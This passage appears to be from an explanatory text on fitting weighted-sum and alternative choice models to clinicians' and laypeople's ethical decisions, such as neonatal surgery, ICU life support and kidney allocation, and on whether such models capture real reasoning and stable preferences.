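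Close calls reveal the most about a doctor's weights. Under the logit formula, the information an answer provides about a weight is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the doctor could go either way and about 0.05 when the doctor is 95% likely to choose one option. Researchers therefore use software to pick the combinations of features that should reveal the most about the weights. This makes good use of doctors' limited time, but the weights then come mostly from dilemmas, and routine cases on a ward may look quite different.

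### Surgery or comfort care for newborns

Caspar Chorus, a professor of choice behaviour in Delft, had spent nearly twenty years modelling choices before he co-founded Councyl, a company that applies the method to small groups of experts. Chorus calls this "using an old hammer in a new way" in Diemel's *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, a profile of the company written when it had about ten paying customers. The motivating example is an intensive-care specialist who must decide in the middle of the night whether to admit a Covid patient, with no colleague to ask. The AI in Councyl's product, BAIT (Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology), is a logit model, so anyone can read its weights. It is fitted to the answers of a few dozen professionals, not to patient records.

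The founding study by ten Broeke and colleagues was about necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease that mainly affects very premature babies. About a third of babies with the disease need emergency surgery and will die without it. But up to half die during or soon after the operation, and more than three-quarters have long-term problems, such as impaired neurological development. Doctors and parents must choose between surgery and comfort care.

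Two paediatric surgeons and two neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) chose 14 features, including birth weight, the prognosis from a brain ultrasound and the parents' wishes. Eleven neonatologists and four surgeons then each judged 35 invented cases, giving 525 recommendations for or against surgery. Five features accounted for about three-quarters of the total importance. The odds of a recommendation to operate were 8.6 times as high when the parents favoured surgery as when they favoured comfort care. Going from 24 to 26 weeks of gestation multiplied the odds by more than five, while going from 26 to 28 weeks raised them by only about a fifth.

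On average, the model's predicted share of experts recommending surgery was within 4.5 percentage points of the actual share. A close match was to be expected, because the model had 22 adjustable numbers and the comparison used the same 35 cases it was fitted to.

*Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, nationwide version, which put 35 such cases to 62 Dutch specialists. Surgeons recommended operating in 62% of the cases and neonatologists in 57%. The two groups also gave different weight to one factor, the stability of the baby's circulation. A one-step improvement in it multiplied the odds of recommending surgery by 3.6 among surgeons and 2.0 among neonatologists. The team suggests that surgeons think more about whether the child will survive the operation, and neonatologists more about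 later disability.

In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) tested the models on real cases instead of invented ones. They compared the models with past decisions about 40 babies at the Groningen hospital, half of whom had surgery and half comfort care. A model built from that hospital's own experts matched 85% of the decisions, and the nationwide model matched 80%.

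These figures depend on the cut-off between advising surgery and advising against it. The team set it at 76% for the local model and 89% for the national one, to balance the two kinds of error in the same 40 cases. A doctor would more naturally read anything above 50% as support for surgery. With a 50% cut-off, the national model would have supported surgery for at least three-quarters of the babies who received comfort care. The doctors who entered the babies' features from the records could also see how each case had ended, which may have influenced their entries and made the match look better than it would for predictions made in advance.

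Some of the mismatches suggest that parents' wishes counted for more on the ward than in the experiment. Both models favoured comfort care for three babies who had surgery, and the parents of all three wanted the operation. Five babies received comfort care although at least one model favoured surgery, and the parents of three of them wanted comfort care. Such a gap between imagined and real choices is known as hypothetical bias.

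### Life support in Amsterdam

During the pandemic, De Metz, Thoral and colleagues applied BAIT to adult intensive care in *Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions* (2021). They collected 1,000 admission decisions from 40 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals and found that frailty and age were among the most important factors. Thoral and colleagues returned to the same hospitals for the 2026 study of patients already on life support.

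Six intensive-care specialists and a team of choice modellers first listed the features that might matter. In January 2023, 23 doctors completed a pilot, and their feedback led the team to clarify the features, remove medically implausible combinations and replace the written patient stories with forms that listed each feature. The final experiment ran from December 2023 to April 2024. The 36 doctors who finished it, 26 specialists and 10 fellows (doctors training in the specialty), each judged 25 hypothetical patients. For each patient, they could choose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw life support.

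Twelve features described each patient: age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, whether the patient was deteriorating or merely failing to improve, burden of suffering, expected further stay, expected impairment of five organ systems after discharge (heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion), and whether the patient or family would accept the likely physical disabilities. The most influential were age, whether the patient or family would accept the disabilities, expected heart and lung impairment, and frailty.

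The age coefficient for continuing rather than withdrawing was −1.85 per 15-year step, so each step divides those odds by about 6.4 (exp(1.85)), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 10. If the doctors were equally likely to choose any of the three options for some patient, the model would predict a 10% chance of continuing, 25% of the trial and 65% of withdrawal for an otherwise identical patient 15 years older. The factor of 6.4 is an average over the steps, because the team assumed that each step had the same effect, although supplementary models suggested that the effect of age differed between steps.

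Learning that the patient would probably find the disabilities unacceptable divided the odds by about 27, a larger effect than any single step in age. Age still ranks first because the study's patients spanned three age steps, from 40 to 85. If the oldest had been 70, age and values would have been almost equally important.

The expected length of further stay made no detectable difference, although doctors in the planning sessions had thought it would. They may have misjudged how they make these decisions. Thoral and colleagues offer other explanations, including that doctors know such forecasts are unreliable and that a length of stay means little on a form that gives no diagnosis.

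The model's goodness of fit was 0.25 on McFadden's ρ², which is zero for a model that gives every option the same probability and one for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 are conventionally considered good, but the published log-likelihoods imply that the model gave the option a doctor chose an average probability of about 45% (a geometric mean), compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The model had therefore learned a good deal about the doctors, but most individual answers remained uncertain.

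The differences between the two hospitals were not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Specialists and fellows did differ overall, but frailty was the only individual feature on which they differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. One step up in frailty halved the odds of continuing among specialists and divided them by about 22 among fellows. However, the fellows' coefficients for continuing were larger for 11 of the 12 features, which could mean only that they answered more consistently. Estimates from small samples also tend to be too large, and only ten fellows took part. Even allowing for this, frailty stands out, because fellows gave one step in frailty slightly more weight than a 15-year step in age, while specialists gave it only 40% as much weight as the age step.

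### What the doctor sees

In the published example of the Amsterdam system's screen, 9% of peers would continue treatment. The screen also colours each feature the doctor has entered, using green if it favours continuing and red if it favours withdrawal, with a stronger colour for a larger effect.

The published coefficients are enough to calculate the system's prediction for a new patient. One example is a 70-year-old who is neither improving nor deteriorating, is moderately frail, had a life expectancy of more than five years before this illness, is suffering little, and is expected to leave with mild heart trouble and moderate lung and neurological impairment. The other features are at their mildest levels.

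| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, would possibly accept the disabilities | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| The same patient aged 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 70, would most likely not accept them | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The one-week trial becomes the most popular option for the 85-year-old, for whom continuing and withdrawing treatment are evenly balanced. Thoral and colleagues similarly interpret the trial as an option for cases where full treatment seems excessive but immediate withdrawal seems premature.

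The percentages predict what a doctor's colleagues would do, which ten Broeke et al. distinguish from a guideline on what the doctor should do. They acknowledge that the software could carry the experts' misjudgments into real decisions. Thoral et al. add that it may reinforce majority opinion, and that the experiment captured a single moment, whereas doctors on a ward keep reassessing the patient. Four authors have ties to Councyl as owner, co-founder or employees, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

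### What a group average conceals

The Amsterdam model has *fixed coefficients*, which means it uses one set of weights for everybody. Suppose half the doctors in a department decide like Ames, who chooses the 82-year-old man 65% of the time, and half like Brandt, who chooses him 23% of the time. Overall, the department will choose him about 44% of the time. A model with fixed coefficients would predict roughly 44% for each doctor, which is fine as a forecast for the department but wrong for both Ames and Brandt.

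Bassford and colleagues first fitted one set of weights to all 303 British consultants, which gave age 24% of the total importance and the family's views 20%. They then fitted a *latent-class* model, which assumes that the doctors belong to a small number of types, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and size of each type together. They found four types. About 31% of the consultants gave extra weight to age, 33% decided mainly on age, 17% gave all eight features similar importance, and 18% mainly followed the family. The single set of weights had made the family's views look fairly important to every consultant, although they were secondary for most and decisive for a minority.

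The team also built online simulators that show consultants which type they probably belong to. A type comes closer to a consultant's personal rule than an average does, but two consultants of the same type may still disagree about many patients.

### Recovering one doctor's weights

The alternative, fitting a separate model to each doctor, is impossible in the Amsterdam experiment because it would mean estimating 26 coefficients from 25 answers. Even a much simpler model can fail. If Ames chooses the more urgent patient in all six comparable pairs, the best-fitting weight for urgency is infinite, because every increase in the weight makes those six answers more probable.

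A *random-coefficient* model, also called mixed logit, deals with this as the multilevel model does for ratings, by pulling each person's weights towards the group's average. It usually assumes that the weights follow a bell curve across the group. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used such a model to study how households choose an electricity supplier. They first pooled everyone's choices to estimate the average weights and how widely they vary. They then worked out which weights were most plausible for each customer, given that distribution and the customer's own choices. By Bayes' rule,

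plausibility of weights β for one person ∝ (probability of that person's choices given β) × (how common β is in the group).

Suppose the typical doctor in Ames's department has a 62% chance of choosing the more urgent patient in a certain kind of pair, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5 in the formula. Suppose also that the differences for individual doctors have a standard deviation of 1. After Ames chooses the urgent patient six times out of six, the most plausible score difference for Ames is about 1.55, or an 82% chance of choosing the urgent patient. This is between the typical doctor's 62% and the 100% in Ames's own answers. If Ames made the same choice 24 times out of 24, the estimate would rise to 92%.

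A *hierarchical Bayesian* model estimates the weights of the group and of each doctor together. The computer draws plausible weights for each doctor, given the current estimate of the group and the doctor's answers. It then updates the group's average and spread to fit those weights, and repeats the two steps thousands of times. This produces a range of plausible weights for each doctor, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. Software that acts on the weights could then ask Ames for a decision whenever different plausible weights would put different patients first.

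Both methods work least well in small groups, where BAIT is usually applied. Describing how twelve weights vary across a group, including which ones tend to rise and fall together, takes 78 numbers. An electricity company may survey hundreds of customers, but the Amsterdam study had 36 doctors. Researchers can simplify, for example by assuming that the weights vary independently, but the individual estimates then depend partly on that assumption. The bell curve can also mislead if a department has two camps, because assuming that most doctors are near the middle will pull the estimates for both camps towards a position that nobody holds.

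Economists have had little reason to worry about this, since they usually want to predict a market. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* quotes Allenby and Rossi's 1999 complaint that economists often treat differences between people as a "statistical nuisance". BAIT's developers knew of the alternative, and ten Broeke and colleagues list mixed logit among the models the technique can use, but the published BAIT studies used fixed weights.

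Thoral and colleagues have released their respondents' data, so another team could fit a random-coefficient model to the same 900 answers. The team could set aside five answers from each doctor, estimate each doctor's weights from the other twenty, and check whether these personal weights predict the five set aside better than the group's weights do. If they don't, either the doctors' rules are very similar or twenty answers per doctor are too few to tell them apart.

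Even accurate personal weights would properly describe how a doctor decides only if the doctor adds up weighted features. In a 2023 review co-written by BAIT's co-founder, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues warn that choice models account for only some characteristics of moral decision-making and will probably give wrong results when applied to moral choices.

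## Does a weighted sum describe how people reason about ethical cases?

Policy capturing and choice experiments usually fit a weighted sum, which may predict a doctor's answers very well even if the doctor never adds anything up. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that even a formula that predicted all of a person's judgments perfectly would not reveal the mental process behind them, because a different formula might predict them equally well. He took the term *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so analysing their composition can't distinguish them, but their crystals have different structures. Similarly, a paramorphic model of judgment predicts a person's answer from the facts of a case without showing how the person reached it.

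Hoffman didn't think this made such models useless, since a psychologist who only wants to predict judgments can ignore the process behind them. But software that stands in for Ames will be used on patients unlike those in the experiment, and rules that give the same answers for the experiment's patients may give different answers for the new ones.

### When two rules give the same answers

If Ames does put urgency first and use benefit only to break ties, Ames's rule is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A researcher who doesn't know this scores both features from 1 to 10 and fits the rule 3 × urgency + benefit. The fitted rule chooses the same patient as Ames in most pairs, so those pairs don't reveal the error.

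| Patient A | Patient B | Urgency first | 3 × urgency + benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency 9, benefit 3 | Urgency 6, benefit 9 | A | A (30 to 27) |
| Urgency 5, benefit 8 | Urgency 5, benefit 4 | A | A (23 to 19) |
| Urgency 7, benefit 2 | Urgency 4, benefit 8 | A | A (23 to 20) |
| Urgency 9, benefit 3 | Urgency 8, benefit 9 | A | B (33 to 30) |

If the researcher draws pairs at random from all the possible scores, the two rules choose opposite patients in just under 5% of them. In about another 2%, the weighted sum is tied but Ames's rule picks the more urgent patient. The rules choose opposite patients only when one patient is slightly more urgent and the other has much more to gain. A weight of 10 for urgency would reproduce Ames's rule exactly, but so few pairs distinguish a weight of 10 from a weight of 3 that a short experiment could easily miss the difference. If each feature had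 only three levels, scored 1 to 3, the two rules would agree about every pair, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

A wrong rule can do more damage outside the range of the study. For example, a doctor might give one extra point to any patient with children, however many. If the study's patients have no children, one or two, the best-fitting straight line adds half a point per child and is never off by more than a third of a point. For a patient with six children, the line adds three points instead of the doctor's one.

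### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Ames could depart from a weighted sum in several other ways, and each one shows up only in certain cases.

| Rule | Ames's version | Cases that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Waiting time counts only after four hours | Several waiting times, with a jump in Ames's ratings between two of them |
| Diminishing weight | Ten more years of life count for less if the patient already stands to gain thirty | Equal steps at the low and high ends of the range |
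| Interaction | Blame counts only against patients who aren't urgent | Blame varied separately among urgent and non-urgent patients |
| Lexicographic rule | Urgency decides and benefit breaks ties | A small lead in urgency against a large lead in benefit |
| Veto | A patient who has refused intensive care never gets the bed | Such a patient with every other advantage |
| Taboo trade-off | Ames refuses to weigh a life against the cost of treatment | A chance to reject the comparison |

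A researcher can't detect thresholds or diminishing weights in a feature with only two levels, because a straight line fits any two points. Each further level adds one number to estimate, so five features at four levels each require 15 numbers instead of five. At five cases per number, the low end of the Scottish maternity team's range, the experiment grows from 25 cases to 75.

The number of possible interactions grows faster, since ten features make 45 pairs. Interactions are also often small. In the eight ratings that produced Ames's first fitted rule, a large benefit added 16 points for urgent patients and 12 for the others. This is an interaction of 1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. With the same scatter, Ames would have to rate about 140 patients to reduce the margin to 1 point. A researcher is better off testing the few interactions that practitioners mention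 than looking for all of them.

A researcher can detect a lexicographic rule with far fewer cases by choosing them deliberately. Twenty pairs for which "urgency first" and the weighted sum predict different choices are enough for a good test, but a researcher who drew pairs at random would need more than 400 to get those twenty. To choose the pairs, the researcher must already know which feature Ames puts first, so the test needs a second session or software that picks each pair based on the earlier answers.

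No finite number of cases can prove that a veto has no exceptions. If Ames passes over the vetoed patient ten times out of ten, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and after thirty out of thirty it could still be as high as about 10%. The veto also has no finite weight, for the same reason that Ames's six urgent choices out of six had none.

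Taboo trade-offs are hardest to detect when people are forced to choose. Ames will pick somebody if required to, and the fitted model will then include an exchange rate for a comparison that Ames finds offensive. Offering a "can't choose" option avoids this. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied indecision itself by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, whereas earlier work had concentrated on strict preferences. A refusal is ambiguous, though, because the patients may be too close to call. Follow-up pairs can help distinguish the two cases, since making one option much better should settle the matter if Ames is merely torn, but not if Ames rejects the comparison itself.

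### How people explained their kidney decisions

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out which of these rules people use. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about patients should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. Six features described each patient: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

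The team built the first pair separately for each participant, setting two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which people had often changed their answers. They were still difficult, with participants splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

Four participants made hard choices by giving each patient points, much like a weighted sum. One gave patient A three points (for dependents, years of life and normal body weight) and patient B two (for working hours and time on the waiting list), then added that dependents and years of life counted for more. Eight others decided by a single prominent feature. In the third pair, one of them chose the patient who would live longer. Another felt that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, so went by time on the waiting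 list and chose the other patient.

Many participants first simplified the problem. Half applied a threshold to a feature or transformed it in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it leaves one child or two. Four counted waiting time only when it reached roughly five to ten years, the life expectancy on dialysis that the interviewers had mentioned. Some ignored small differences. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways.

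A standard linear model has trouble with all of this. It gives every one-unit increase in a feature the same weight, regardless of the starting level or the patients' other features. Some versions use only the difference between the two patients, so they treat "two children against one" the same as "one child against none". Keswani and colleagues also doubt that a single score for expected good can easily accommodate concerns about fairness or past misconduct, because some people treat fairness as a limit on what they may consider.

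While explaining their reasoning, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of some of their judgments. A regression would treat the answers before and after such a change of mind as a single, noisy policy.

The interviews don't rule out weighted sums, however. The team described five strategies to participants, including gut feeling and least regret. Most rated if-then rules and weighing features highest, and many chose weighing as the best match for what they did. Participants could say which features weighed more, but not by how much. Three pairs per person are also too few to check whether anyone's reported rule predicts their choices.

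### Models designed to follow the reasoning

Several of the same researchers then tried to learn such rules from choices alone. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, split a decision into two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or reducing it to yes or no, and then combines the edited features to compare the patients. In the formula, a curve *h* for each feature replaces the usual weight:

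P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ(h(A) − h(B)))).

If every curve is a straight line, the model is the logit formula used in choice experiments. But a curve can also jump at a threshold, level off or stay flat, as long as it never changes direction. To allow for interactions, one feature can alter the curves of the others. For patients with four features at three levels each, a weighted sum needs four numbers, separate curves need eight, and letting one feature alter the other three curves brings the total to 20.

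A model that flexible needs many answers. Cousins and colleagues used the data behind *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. After exclusions, the data averaged about 383 choices per person for 15 people in one study and about 330 per person for 40 people in another. The team also simulated five decision-makers with known rules. One, for instance, preferred a patient with any dependents, then the one with more years to gain, then the one who had waited longer. For every person and simulation, the team trained each model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times.

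| Model | 15-person study | 40-person study | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The simulations support Hoffman's warning. The weighted sum correctly predicted 85% of choices made by programs that followed thresholds, tie-breaks and simple counts of advantages, so accuracy at that level is no evidence that a person weighs and adds. The two-stage model gained four percentage points where the true rules were known to be non-linear.

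With real people, it improved accuracy by at most one point, much less than accuracy varied from person to person. Most participants' judgments may have been close to a weighted sum. But most features in these studies had only three levels, which leaves little room for thresholds to show, and some of the missing 10% must be inconsistency that no rule could predict.

The fitted curves give a more detailed picture. One participant seemed to care most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, but a second added little, and years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. This account resembles what people said in the interviews. The model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, compared with 76% for a weighted sum, but both figures varied by four or five points between repetitions, so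 it is hard to prefer the model on accuracy alone. Cousins and colleagues could check the curves against the true rules for simulated decision-makers but not for this participant, and they say that the explanations need testing with real users.

### Do people know their own weights?

If fitted rules can't settle how someone reasons, asking for the person's principles may not settle it either. The weights that Page's psychology students said they gave to ethical principles failed to predict their judgments, even in the case of the Jehovah's Witnesses' child. That case sets beneficence directly against respect for autonomy, yet the weights for those two principles had correlations of 0.06 and −0.01 with the students' ratings.

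The limited variation in the weights can only be part of the explanation, because some students' weights differed widely. One student gave avoiding harm 48% of the total weight, while another gave it 7% and confidentiality 47%. The weights were also unreliable, because students often contradicted themselves when comparing the principles. Their average inconsistency score was 0.32, against a recommended maximum of 0.10.

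Page thinks the most likely explanation is that nobody has a model of how people apply a principle to a case. In a weighted sum, each weight must be multiplied by a value for the case, so we can't use a student's weight for avoiding harm to predict a judgment without also knowing how much harm the student thinks the action would do. Two students with identical principles could disagree about the transfusion because one of them sees overriding the parents as a serious harm in itself. The weights may also change with circumstances. Page cites a study in which Israeli social workers gave their principles different importance from case to case.

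People might do better if asked about the features of the cases themselves. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used, then compared the points with the weights fitted to their judgments. Two of the judges had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts. One judge's points matched the fitted weights closely. The other's diverged, especially on three of the facts, even though a weighted sum predicted this judge's estimates with a correlation of 0.95. So a weighted sum can closely fit someone's judgments even if they can't report the weights accurately.

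Hoffman also describes a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described an intricate method in which some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into a formula with interactions and curves. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores. The psychologist had also overestimated the importance of both interactions. Hoffman wondered whether people like to believe they are more complex than they are, but admitted that he was generalising from a sample of one.

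His formula was also only one way to translate the psychologist's words. A later reanalysis, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, found that earlier researchers had failed to detect complex judgment because they lacked good non-linear models. In a well-known dataset of clinicians judging mental disorder from personality-test profiles, models that accounted for how widely a profile's scores were scattered fitted the judgments better than the linear model did. Hoffman's psychologist may therefore have used patterns, but been mistaken about which ones.

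### What people look at

Eye-tracking records the decision process without relying on people's own descriptions of it. Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022) combined it with policy capturing in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*. In their study, 26 students and 18 professionals, all with scientific training, rated 30 possible research collaborations. Each case listed 16 features and showed the level of each on a five-point scale. These were business judgments, but an ethical vignette with many features would make similar demands on attention.

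The participants soon became selective. On average, they skipped about two of the 16 written descriptions in the first case and about seven in the last cases. They may have skipped these because they remembered them, since the descriptions never changed. But the marks changed from case to case, and the number that participants never looked at directly also rose, from about six to about eight. Unless they could read a mark with their peripheral vision, roughly half the features cannot have influenced those later ratings. A fitted weight is then an average over cases in which the person used the feature and cases in which they ignored it.

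Attention and fitted weights were somewhat related. Participants were less likely to skip features that had a statistically significant weight in their own regression, and features that they later ranked as important. The relationship between attention and weights is probably stronger than it looks, because each regression estimated 16 weights from only 30 ratings and must have misclassified some features.

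Pizzo and colleagues also report that rankings of the features by fitted weight, by stated importance and by viewing time did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that people know how they weigh the features, because any two complete rankings of 16 items have the same average rank, 8.5. A test for a difference in average rank would find none even if one ranking were the reverse of the other.

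People may also look at a feature without giving it weight. Ames, for example, may study a patient's age carefully before deciding to disregard it. The order in which people look at features could be more revealing, since someone who puts urgency first can compare the two patients' urgency and stop if it differs, while someone who adds up points has to read on. But in this experiment the features stayed in the same positions and people tended to read from top to bottom, so the order would have revealed little about their priorities.

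### What interviews and think-aloud records add

Interviews can reveal why someone gives a factor a certain weight, and that reason may determine how the weight applies to new cases. Some of the kidney participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. If a vignette states only drinks per day, both groups would get a negative weight for alcohol. But they would disagree about a patient who quit drinking five years ago, because the first group would have little reason to count the past drinking against that patient. Interviews can also reveal a person's thresholds, or that they want information the vignette left out.

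What researchers learn about people's reasoning seems to depend on when they ask. In a *think-aloud* study, participants say what they are thinking while they decide. The kidney interviews came close to this. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave for particular choices than from their later ratings of the five strategies. When rating the strategies, many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

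But explaining a judgment aloud can also change it. The four participants who changed their minds did so while giving their reasons, and might not have if they had answered silently. Keswani and colleagues see this as learning, which a good method should capture. But a researcher who asks Ames for reasons may also record a policy that Ames didn't have before being asked. And a fluent explanation may be a justification that Ames thought of after making the judgment.

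Keswani and colleagues recommend adding short interviews to surveys, and the two methods can check each other. If Ames says that urgency always comes first, the researcher can write twenty pairs in which one patient is slightly more urgent and the other has far more to gain. The weighted sum predicts that Ames will choose the less urgent patient every time, while the stated rule predicts the opposite. If the choices contradict the stated rule, Ames may have misdescribed the rule or stated one that Ames would like to follow but doesn't. Only Ames can say whether the triage assistant should follow the stated rule or the pattern in the choices.

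## Do people judge the same case the same way twice?

A pattern in Ames's choices is worth building into a triage assistant only if Ames would still choose that way next week. To test whether people's choices are this stable, researchers show them the same cases again, often days later and with the details in a different order, and count how many answers change.

### Two kinds of stability

*Response stability* describes a person's answers to one case. It is the share of presentations on which they give their most frequent answer:

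response stability = (times the person gave their usual answer) / (times they saw the case).

If Ames sees the man of 82 and the woman of 30 ten times and puts the man first eight times, Ames's response stability for that pair is 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who chose by coin toss would still average about 62% over ten presentations, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

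*Model stability* describes the whole rule. A researcher fits one rule to Monday's answers and another to Friday's, applies both to thousands of random pairs of patients, and counts how often they pick the same patient. Since even unrelated rules agree on some pairs by chance, the formula corrects for that:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two rules agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.

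Researchers need both measures. With weights of 0.6 for urgency and 0.2 for benefit, Ames had a 65% chance of choosing the man. If Ames saw that pair many times, Ames would choose the woman about a third of the time, even though the rule never changed. In an easier pair, where one patient leads by six points on both features, Ames would choose that patient 99% of the time. So would Brandt, whose weights are 0.4 and 0.4. A researcher who repeated only easy pairs like this one therefore wouldn't notice if Ames switched to Brandt's rule.

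### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measured both kinds of stability in two online studies. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, answering 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats hard to recognise, so the new order may have caused some of the changes in answers. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52.

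Three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, and participants gave their usual answer to these about 99% of the time. On the three harder pairs, they gave a different answer 5% to 10% of the time in the first study and 12% to 14% in the second. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, which doesn't match its tables.) On each hard pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while eight or nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. Someone answering by coin toss would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time.

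These percentages are lower than the chance that two answers will differ. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time has an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) of giving different answers on two occasions.

The team also fitted a separate rule to each session. Rules from different sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, before correction for chance, while rules for different people agreed on about 74%. The team simulated participants who followed a strict order of priorities without error. Rules fitted to their sessions agreed on only 88% of pairs, so 60 answers are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule exactly.

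People agreed with themselves only six points more than with strangers, but the gap would probably be wider if both comparisons used equal amounts of data. The team used all of each person's answers to fit the rules for comparing different people, but only about 60 answers per session to fit the rules for comparing one person's sessions, which made the session rules less accurate. The eight-point gap between real and simulated participants is also hard to interpret. The simulated participants never wavered on close calls, whereas a real person who wavers will produce less similar session rules even if the underlying rule is fixed.

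An older experiment suggests that people can keep the same rule but apply it inconsistently. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 undergraduates rated whether it would be acceptable to build each of 50 hypothetical public utility plants, then rated them again two weeks later. Predictions from rules fitted to the students' ratings were more stable than the ratings themselves. They were also more stable than predictions from the weights the students said they used.

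### A larger study and its dropouts

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a bigger study by several of the same researchers. Members of the public completed up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart, and in each one made 60 decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

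Participants departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of presentations, depending on the pair, and more often on difficult pairs. With six to ten presentations per person, random answers would have departed from the usual one 34% to 38% of the time, so the rate for the hardest pairs was more than half that expected by chance.

Rules fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). Response stability and model stability were much more strongly correlated, at 0.65. When the team split participants at the median on each measure, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and the two mixed groups had 49 and 55 members.

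The unstable participants were harder to predict. The team trained a small neural network on each person's answers, and these networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors in every group. For participants unstable on both measures, the personal networks also tended to get worse as the number of questions since training grew.

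The participants who finished all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by importance. The scores matched the fitted weights least well among people with stable answers, apparently because these people relied on few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear in the rankings.

These findings come from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks and only 132 completed all five sessions. People who return for several sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, and may also be more consistent. If the 404 had changed 10% of their answers and the others would have changed 20%, the average for all 1,410 would be about 17%. Dropout can also distort trends across sessions,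 because the people in the last session aren't a random selection of those in the first.

### Why answers change

Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Which answers change | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Mostly answers about patients who score almost equally under the person's own rule | It stays the same |
| Inattention | Answers to easy pairs as well as hard ones, especially hasty answers | It stays the same but predicts less well |
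| Simplification with practice | Early answers differ from later ones, which settle down | It uses fewer features over time |
| Reflection | Answers to similar cases change together and don't change back | It changes for reasons the person can give |

The best-supported explanation for why people change their answers is that the case was a close call. In the second of the earlier kidney studies, responses to the hard pairs were more stable when the gap between the two patients' fitted scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). The number of features that differed mattered much less. The three hard pairs and one uncontroversial pair each differed on all five features, but stability was 86% to 88% for the hard pairs and 99% for the uncontroversial one.

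That correlation is flawed because the team calculated the scores from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so a changed answer could make a pair look closer than it was. Keswani and colleagues calculated the scores from only the non-repeated pairs and still found less stability on close calls. Their measure has a different weakness, because people who answer erratically get small weights, which make the gap between scores small on every pair. The earlier study avoided this by putting everyone's weights on a common scale.

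People who decide a close case differently on different days may be indifferent between the options. If Ames considers two patients equally deserving, choosing one on Monday and the other on Friday involves no change of policy. Software that always picked the same patient would be more consistent than Ames, but its choice would be no better justified.

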